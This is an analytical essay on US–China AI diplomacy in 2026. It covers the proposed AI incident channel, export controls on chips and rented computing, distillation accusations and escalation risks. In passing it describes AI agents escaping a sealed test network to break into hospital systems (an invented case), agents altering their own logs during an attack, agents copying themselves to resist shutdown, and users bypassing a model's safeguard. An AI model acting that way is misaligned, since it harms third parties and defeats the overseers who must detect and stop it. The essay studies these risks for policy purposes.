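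When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, calls this the leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), though he concedes that it may sound easy to agree on. Neither government had announced plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the statement probably required no change of policy. But the commitment was narrow enough to understand, and both governments published it.

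Trump and Chinese officials returned to the subject when he visited Beijing in May 2026, this time out of concern about criminals and terrorists. The US developer Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that Bessent promised a protocol of best practices to keep such models away from "non-state bad actors". Such a protocol would protect both governments from third parties but would do little if one country's own system damaged the other.

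In describing the May talks, the United States also presented itself as a leader setting terms, while China presented the two countries as equals. Bessent told CNBC that the United States would "put in US best practices, US values on this" and then offer them to the world. According to Avcioglu's *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. China's foreign ministry spoke of a dialogue between two leading AI powers for the common welfare of the international community, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. By September, according to Kimmel, the governments had still released few details.

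On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The talks took place within consultations on economics and trade, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive.

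Before Xi arrived in Washington that week, Trump wrote that SI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China felt the same. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). At the end of the visit, the governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue.

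### Two texts and two names

Each government published its own account of the September agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and The Straits Times quotes the Chinese foreign ministry.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI), which both leaders had agreed to use | AI |
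| Regular talks | A US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A China–US AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that negotiators probably agreed on the wording and each side then inserted its own term for the technology. If so, the different terms don't reflect a dispute about scope, since the American one covers AI in general. The difference could still cause trouble in a crisis, because an official warned of a "superintelligence incident" may picture something far worse than a coding program that has entered the wrong network.

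More important, the White House did not explain what would count as an incident, as Stan points out. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. These cases call for different people, since police and security services would investigate a stolen model, while finance ministries and central banks would handle a market crash.

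American officials also set limits on the talks straight away. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought cooperation was hard because China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in talking, which could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them.

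The leaders also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An AI incident could easily require both channels, one for the engineers who can identify the program and another for the commanders deciding whether to treat the incident as an attack.

### Minimum guardrails in Shenzhen

Bessent described the next step in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that officials would settle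 the details of the channel at the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

If they did, they did not disclose the result. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and also had trade, farm purchases and Iran to discuss. Trump then told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). That article converts sums of money into yen, so it may have translated Trump's words back into English from a Japanese report. KJZZ reports that when Trump promised joint guardrails in Washington the next day, his stated reason was that super intelligence "may be too super".

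"Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, and no joint text on AI from Shenzhen has come to light. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Xi had been using that formula for months.

The understanding on military decisions rests mainly on Bessent's television interview of 20 November. He listed it among the trip's main achievements but worded it in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version would cover a ship's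 gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments put it in writing, so each can hold the other to the wording.

In September both governments promised an exchange by late November, but by then neither had announced a separate session of the dialogue. They may count the leaders' own meeting as that exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expected them to have to decide on tariff cuts and the trade truce. Both issues would take up time the leaders could otherwise spend on the channel.

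### What neither government would know

Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that American and Chinese developers don't yet give their governments the information the channel would carry. The argument is persuasive because the problem would remain even if both governments sincerely wanted to warn each other.

The United States lacks the federal reporting duty that the channel would need, and the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act are both stalled in Congress. State laws only partly fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state's emergency services office but normally gives them 15 days, which is adequate for keeping records but far too slow for warning a foreign government. The federal scheme for early access to new models would not solve the problem either, because it covers a model's capabilities before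 release, not incidents after deployment.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for advanced AI, is also short of money. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, which leaves CAISI about $250,000 for each, while British developers released one. Comparing the two budgets per domestic model is a little unfair because the British institute tests American models too, but this also means that some of the best government knowledge about American systems may be in London.

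China has the opposite problem. Its government can order companies to disclose information but has split oversight of them among several agencies. An incident at a Chinese laboratory could first reach the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry or the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency). The first agency to hear of it would have to decide whether to tell the others, and the security services would want a say before any information went abroad.

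Chinese companies have their own reasons not to disclose incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which already suffers abroad, Khaleej Times reports. American companies have to consider lawsuits and share prices, though some published their incidents in 2026 without being legally required to. Voluntary disclosure is better than nothing, but the company chooses when to make it.

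Lee and Hedlin propose that Washington make its testing policy public and binding, and that an industry body or government agency choose and pay the outside auditors so that a developer can't pick a lenient one. In China, they propose that the Cyberspace Administration set the rules for reporting, technical institutes develop the tests, and the planning agency weigh the effect on investment. They also point to a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia that sorts models into green (safe to publish in full), yellow (staged or restricted release) and red (no release until a review).

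The colours would suit a US–China channel. If both governments sorted models the same way, they could agree to call each other about any incident involving a red model, without describing what the model can do. But the framework sorts models before release, and an incident can also start when someone connects a harmless-looking model to the wrong system.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American developer sets several hundred AI agents a hacking exercise on a Friday evening, on a test network it believes is sealed. The agents find a way onto the internet and break into a Chinese hospital group's computers, mistaking them for part of the exercise. By Saturday morning, three hospitals cannot open their patient records. This invented case is similar to what specialists expect. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to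 a network in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning, and Chan gave the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Someone at the company has to detect the incident, but the agents may have altered their own logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do during their attack on the platform Hugging Face in July. The victim or a stranger may also find out first. In October 2026, outside investigators reported a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent replied that the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models, which complicated the question of whose agents they were. If agents use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the model's original developer may see none of their activity.

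Suppose a company's engineers find a breach at noon on a Saturday and call its lawyers. The lawyers want to know how it happened before anyone outside the company hears of it, and no federal law requires them to report it quickly. If the company decides to tell the government, it needs a phone number that someone answers on weekends. Calling the wrong office could delay the report by half a day.

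**Decision to notify.** Officials in Washington now know that an American system is inside a Chinese hospital network, and they have to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. Triolo expects the two governments to need an agreed threshold, and Chan expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. That would keep trivial cases out of the channel, but officials often learn how serious an incident was only after the harm is done. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Intelligence officers may also object to any message, because it would reveal a software weakness that they would rather keep for their own use.

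Whoever decides must also determine whether the incident was accidental or deliberate. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour in research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government can apologise for an accident or offer to help investigate an attack by a criminal on its territory, but it will probably stay silent if its own spies were responsible. The official on duty may not know which of these happened, and the agency that knows may not tell him.

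The existing US–China lines are poorly suited to reporting an AI incident. The leaders have a hotline and the defence ministries have a telephone link, but *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds gaps in their speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A general who picks up the phone may not know what an AI agent is or whom to ask. A useful message would identify the system, the networks it had entered and when it started, explain how to block it, and name an engineer who could answer questions. The line also has to keep working during the incident, so it cannot depend on a network that the agents might disable.

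When Beijing receives the warning on Saturday night, its analysts must judge whether it is true or a cover story for an attack. An example with invented numbers illustrates how they should do this. Suppose they initially consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and know how often the other side sends a warning in each case.

| How the sender behaves | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
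|---|---|---|
| Reports 80 of 100 accidents; sends a false warning in 30 of 100 attacks | 27% | 78% |
| Reports only 40 of 100 accidents; false warnings as before | 43% | 54% |
| Reports 80 of 100 accidents, with details an attacker would supply in only 5 of 100 attacks | 6% | 83% |

In the first row, 100 accidents and 100 attacks would produce 80 honest warnings and 30 false ones, so 27 per cent of warnings would be false. A warning helps a great deal if the sender normally reports its accidents, but very little if it seldom does. Details such as real logs and a way to stop the agents help most, because an attacker who handed them over would spoil the attack, but they are also what the sender's intelligence officers least want to give away.

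The right-hand column shows that without a channel, silence gives the analysts no information, and their estimate of the chance of an attack stays at 50 per cent. Once a reliable channel exists, silence makes an attack look much more likely, so a government that was silent only because its own developer had not told it about an incident would look guilty. Gaps in domestic reporting are therefore more dangerous after the channel opens than before, unless the two sides tell each other plainly how little their companies are required to report.

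China could block the traffic, ask for the logs and wait. But its military network defenders and the people on the incident line work for different bodies, so China could also begin a counter-operation on Saturday afternoon, before the message arrives. The American developer has to stop the agents, which may be hard if they have copied themselves elsewhere. By Sunday the hospitals' patients will have told the press, and Chinese leaders will have to comment publicly.

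The channel could also fail at the next incident if Beijing had published the previous warning as proof of American recklessness, because US officials would hesitate to send another. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* therefore includes consultation and review after an incident, along with shared definitions, routine exchange of information and procedures for notification. A private review lets the injured side express its anger and ask questions.

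### What happened to earlier channels

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) advised both countries to look to the past for ways to reduce AI risks. Some past channels worked under great pressure, but others went unused when they were needed.

| Channel or episode | What the two sides had | What happened when it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | A direct teletype link between the capitals | Leaders exchanged some twenty messages during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 |
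| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Rules and signals for ships and aircraft, and a yearly meeting of the US and Soviet navies | The navies took complaints to each other and kept talking through the tension of the early 1980s |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | A leaders' hotline, a maritime consultation agreement and embassies | American officials spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials; China held the 24 crew for 11 days |
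| Military talks, 2022 | Regular meetings of commanders, defence officials and maritime experts | Beijing cancelled them after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan |
| Balloon, 2023 | A telephone link between the defence ministries | The US defence secretary asked for a call after American forces shot the balloon down, and China declined |

The 1963 hotline was created to speed up communication between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The teletype link cut that to minutes. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying to the ship, not joining the war. An AI incident channel would have to serve a very similar purpose, letting one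 side explain an alarming event before the other acts on it.

None of the three Chinese cases looks like a technical failure. The telephones worked in 2001, and in 2023 the two defence ministries had a line built for such occasions. China's refusal to talk in 2023 was a deliberate signal, and its defence ministry said afterwards that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue because it had used force against the balloon. In 2022 Beijing publicly cancelled the meetings as a punishment, and it restored military contacts only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

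The delay in 2001 has another explanation besides politics. A US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter had collided off the island of Hainan, the Chinese pilot was missing, and the damaged American plane had landed at a Chinese base without permission. Officials in Beijing had to find out what had happened from their own military and wait for the leadership to decide on a position. Until then, the officials who answered the phone had no authority to say anything. An AI channel would have the same problem if the technical staff on the Chinese end could not speak before the leaders had decided, and American staff might also need clearance from the White House.

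Some Chinese strategists have also objected on principle to crisis lines. American ships and aircraft operate close to China far more often than Chinese ones operate near the United States. These strategists argue that a line that makes accidents less dangerous also makes it easier for the Americans to continue these operations, so it is better to leave them a little afraid. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Beijing may see a reason to withhold the channel if it believes the channel lets American laboratories race with less fear of the consequences. Bessent's remark that the talks were possible only because the United States was in the lead would not ease that suspicion.

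A hotline can deliver messages quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that they are true. President Carter used the US–Soviet hotline to protest when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, and he concluded that Moscow's reply was false.

### Whether routine contact builds a habit

The usual reply to this history is that governments answer calls in a crisis if they are used to answering them on ordinary days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". RAND draws a similar lesson from Cold War work on nuclear safety devices, where experts who already knew one another made later cooperation possible. AI experts have had some practice through an unofficial dialogue that Tsinghua University and Brookings have run since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence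 in China and the U.S* (2026).

The events of 2022 cast doubt on this view, because the meetings Beijing cancelled were routine ones. Cancelling regular talks is a convenient way for a government to show displeasure, since it has few immediate consequences. Some of the cancelled meetings fell under the US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, whose format IAPS would adapt for AI. That format resembles the one in the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, but the US–China talks proved much easier to interrupt.

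The difference probably came from how much each navy wanted the rules. By 1972 the Soviet navy sailed all over the world and ran the same risks as the American one, so its admirals needed the rules too. China's navy stayed mostly near home when the 1998 agreement began, and its leaders saw less to gain from it. Two countries are likely to keep up a habit like this when both expect to need it.

For AI, that condition is only partly met. Most of the incidents known by November 2026 came from American laboratories, so Washington would do most of the reporting at first. Beijing would benefit by getting early warnings in return for very little, and Washington might find the arrangement increasingly hard to defend at home. The balance could change as Chinese models improve. Khaleej Times reports that American security companies found models from the Chinese developer Moonshot getting online when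 they should not have.

The channel is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. The Treasury runs the American side, and Bessent told Congress that he is "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Trade negotiators speak to each other often, which helps make contact routine. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng, and if it collapses, the AI channel could close too. A small permanent staff of engineers on each side, with orders to keep the channel open during other disputes, would lower that risk, though leaders could still cancel the orders.

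A warning reduces suspicion more when the sender routinely reports accidents. In the hypothetical hospital case, a warning from a sender that reported 80 of 100 accidents lowered suspicion to 27 per cent, while one from a sender that reported 40 left it at 43 per cent. A government can build the stronger record only by reporting small incidents for years before a large one. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline tested it every hour with harmless texts. The United States and China could begin with a regular test message and an exchange of notes on incidents that the press has already covered, since these are no longer secret.

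## How competition between the United States and China escalates

A government that honestly reports its accidents can still alarm a rival by what it builds. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Two states can arm against each other for years this way, even though neither wants a war. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

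Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A border fortress worries a neighbour less than a tank division does, because a fortress cannot move across the border. Little AI technology is so clearly defensive. A model that finds software flaws helps a bank repair its systems and a spy break into them. From a satellite, a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much the same as one used to plan air strikes.

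Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, say AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors could tell military systems from civilian ones only by prying into both. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. The plan would ease the problem if both militaries accepted marked systems, but a government that expects to need its civilian chips in a war has a reason to keep military and civilian systems hard to tell apart.

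### Spirals and failures of deterrence

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of how conflicts get worse. In a spiral, both states mainly want security, and each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Reassurance helps because a concession eases the other side's fear. Historians often describe the months before the First World War as a spiral. In a failure of deterrence, one state wants to expand and its opponent looks too weak or timid to stop it, so reassurance makes matters worse. The usual example is Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler and he demanded more.

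Suppose Washington lifted half its chip controls as a gesture. If Beijing mainly fears being cut off, it might buy American chips again and feel less need to retaliate. If it means to overtake the United States and use the lead to coerce its neighbours, it would use the chips to train larger models. Tighter controls would give Beijing more reason to retaliate in the first case and limit its training of larger models in the second, so whether a policy is prudent or reckless depends on Beijing's motive.

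Observers can't easily tell whether fear or expansionism drives a state's behaviour on AI, because fearful and expansionist states would do many of the same things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fearful China would respond to chip controls by building its own chips 90 per cent of the time, and an expansionist China 95 per cent. An analyst who starts at even odds and then sees China building chips should raise the probability of expansionism from 50 to only about 51 per cent. The analyst can learn much only from an action that one kind of state would take and the other would avoid, such as accepting inspectors at a military data centre.

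In January 2026 Washington began to license some advanced chips for export to China, but Chinese companies ordered few. This could mean that Beijing fears depending on a supplier that may cut it off again, or that it is determined to beat the United States with its own chips. American intentions are no easier for Beijing to read. US officials say openly that they mean to win, and a state that wants to stay ahead permanently wants more than security, even if it has no plan to attack anyone.

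### Chips and minerals

The economic contest has moved from chips to minerals, then to rented computing power and to the models themselves.

| Date | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools | China's military modernisation |
| October 2023 | Washington extends the controls to weaker chips and more countries | Gaps in the first controls |
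| December 2024 | Washington tightens again; Beijing bans exports of three minerals to the United States | Beijing acts a day after Washington's announcement |
| January 2025 | Washington issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide rationing scheme for chips | Chips reaching China through third countries |
| September–November 2025 | New US rule on subsidiaries, Chinese controls on rare earths, then suspension of both | Each other, then trade talks |
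| January 2026 | Washington partly reopens chip sales to China | A new judgement of US interests |
| May 2026 | Washington confirms that Chinese-owned firms abroad need licences | Doubt about what the rules covered |
| June 2026 | Washington suspends foreign access to two American models | A suspected way round a model's safeguards |
| September–October 2026 | Accusations of copying, a federal ban on DeepSeek, sanctions | Conduct of Chinese companies |
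| November 2026 | Washington controls rented computing; Beijing threatens countermeasures | Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres |

Many of the American restrictions closed a gap left by the previous one. The 2022 rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for Chinese buyers. A year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, regulators switched to performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. They also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale to China.

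Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. The Biden administration responded that month with the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that the rule allowed close allies almost free access to advanced AI chips, allowed arms-embargoed countries none, and set national quotas for dozens of others, including India and Poland.

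The rule of 16 November 2026 replaced that scheme with a narrower one. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any country will give a company based in China, or one whose ultimate parent is based there, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

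If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 750 chips allowed under the limit would together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold for a frontier system, would take more than ten years. A Chinese firm can therefore rent enough chips to serve customers or train modest models, but not to train a frontier model at one site. It can't simply split the work between sites, because the limit applies to linked data centres together. According to National Law Review, chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if their operator starts renting them to Chinese firms.

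The rule is less severe than a ban. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that it requires licences and gives existing operators 90 days to apply. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the published version adds the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). While tightening these controls, Washington used the same rule to abolish the Biden-era control on exports of model weights.

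BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) says the rule stops companies from getting round existing restrictions. By that account, Washington was responding to Chinese companies that had found a lawful way to rent what they could not buy, not to a move by the Chinese government. Beijing sees an American order that extends to data centres in Malaysia and Brazil, so each side can sincerely believe that the other moved first.

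China has responded most clearly with controls on minerals, where it dominates supply. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced new controls on chipmaking equipment and fast memory, published as BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The next day China banned exports of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. This fits the definition of escalation better than any other step in the sequence.

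The exchange in autumn 2025 was larger and ended differently. On 29 September Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Miller & Chevalier (2026) says the rule was meant to stop restricted firms from diverting goods through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths and permanent magnets, which manufacturers need for cars, motors and weapons. Blank Rome reports that after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its measure, the American one until 9 November 2026.

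The episode supports both of Jervis's explanations. A supporter of the spiral explanation can point out that two mutual concessions stopped the escalation within weeks. A hardliner in Beijing can conclude that Washington backed down because China's retaliation hurt it, and a hardliner in Washington can conclude the same about Beijing. If both governments concluded that retaliation worked, each will retaliate harder next time.

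### Models, copying and access

The United States has given similar reasons for loosening and tightening its export controls, so a control's stated purpose reveals little about its direction. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials judge applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case, citing the need to maintain American technological superiority. To get a licence, a seller must show that the exports won't use factory capacity needed for American customers and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. Ten months later, Washington restricted remote access, citing national security.

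By then American officials were also worried about what Chinese firms could learn from American models through distillation, without owning the chips that ran them. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which costs far less than discovering the same abilities by trial and error. Developers routinely and lawfully do this with their own models.

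On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they reached the models by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and by using resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hid where the requests came from. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data.

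The advisory deserves some caution because its chronology is wrong as written. It accuses DeepSeek of using several American models, including GPT-5, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out at the start of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions. They also say that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than saying that Beijing ordered it.

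If the core of the accusation is right, the chip controls probably contributed to the problem. A company that can't get enough computing power gains more from copying a rival's results, and the agencies say the firms wanted to close a performance gap and save on computing. Each successful control therefore makes workarounds more valuable, and those workarounds become a reason for more controls.

In October, the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a jury had convicted him of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage, but a judge threw out the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. On 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

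China's commerce ministry objected to both measures the same day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes the second as an order to stop using AI from Chinese companies in general. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the order applied only to DeepSeek, including tools others had built on its open code, but might serve as a precedent. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" and in the same statement urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue. It did not make the dialogue conditional on ending the sanctions.

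The dispute over access to models had started earlier and at first had little to do with China. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

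The government was apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The order showed that Washington can withdraw a model worldwide at a few hours' notice, and any foreign government that relies on American AI now has to plan for that. The order was not escalation in the strict sense, because it did not respond to a Chinese move. In September the three agencies accused Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

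### Beijing's reply and the politics of second place

Beijing criticised the November rule within a day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and said China would take necessary measures, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry was more careful. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but also asked for consultations.

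Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be. Two days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation. James Chen, a specialist in diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, thought Beijing had prepared for the worst but would rather wait for Washington's next move, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, comments on the rule close on 19 January, and existing data centre operators must have licences by about 17 February. Beijing can therefore continue the truce talks before deciding whether the United States has "insisted".

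Domestic politics pushes Washington towards controls whatever China does. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of failing to keep advanced chips from China, and Bessent complained about the department's delays. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that power struggles between departments had driven the rule, and analysts outside China said much the same. If they are right, Beijing would be wrong to read the rule as a considered signal about American intentions.

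Trump has been both conciliatory and competitive toward China. On the day his administration released the rule, a reporter asked how hard he wanted to press Beijing, and he replied that you don't "want to insult China just before you get there". At the APEC summit he boasted that the United States leads in super intelligence, conceded that the technology had "some bad elements", and rejected any "globalist" regulation that might restrain it. Interfax-Ukraine, which relays Fox News's report of the speech, notes that he has often called for the United States to keep its lead over China. Trump could agree to a hotline while holding these views, but he would find it hard to accept a limit on how fast American companies develop AI.

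The Chinese government is no more willing to slow down than the American one. China's commerce ministry says the country puts equal emphasis on development and security, and it treats American restrictions as an attempt to suppress Chinese companies. Officials who believe this see a proposal for both countries to slow down as another way for the United States to keep its lead. The American government worries that China would use a pause to catch up, and each government's objection makes the other's seem more justified.

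### From secrecy to pre-emption

Technology controls are the economic side of escalation. On the security side, writers on AI strategy fear a progression from secrecy to state-run projects, then to sabotage, and finally to an attack meant to stop a rival before it gets ahead.

Secrecy is the easiest step to justify, because developers have good reasons to protect their models. The three agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers, so that the copied data would be less useful. Reasonable defences like this also make it harder for outsiders to judge what a model can do. Rivals then have to guess, and cautious military planners tend to overestimate.

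**State-run projects** would follow if a government decided that private firms could not guard a technology on which its survival depended. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The United States has not taken over its AI companies, but it has shown that it will use strong pressure. LBC reports that the government put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A state-run project would probably be more secretive than a private one, and Beijing would find it harder to regard an American model as an ordinary product.

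**Sabotage** becomes more tempting as the stakes rise, and it uses some of the same methods as espionage. An attacker who breaks into a developer's network to copy a model can also corrupt the training data or ruin a long training run. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, says frontier AI companies are far from ready to keep out skilled state attackers. Governments have sabotaged other technologies. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 while the instruments showed normal readings.

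**Pre-emption** would be an open attack on data centres or power stations, or a cyberattack on the same scale, by a state that thought it was about to lose its chance. Brundage warns that a government may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its rival can soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. James Fearon doubts that AGI could give anyone that ability, but Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that the decision depends on what leaders believe, which may be false.

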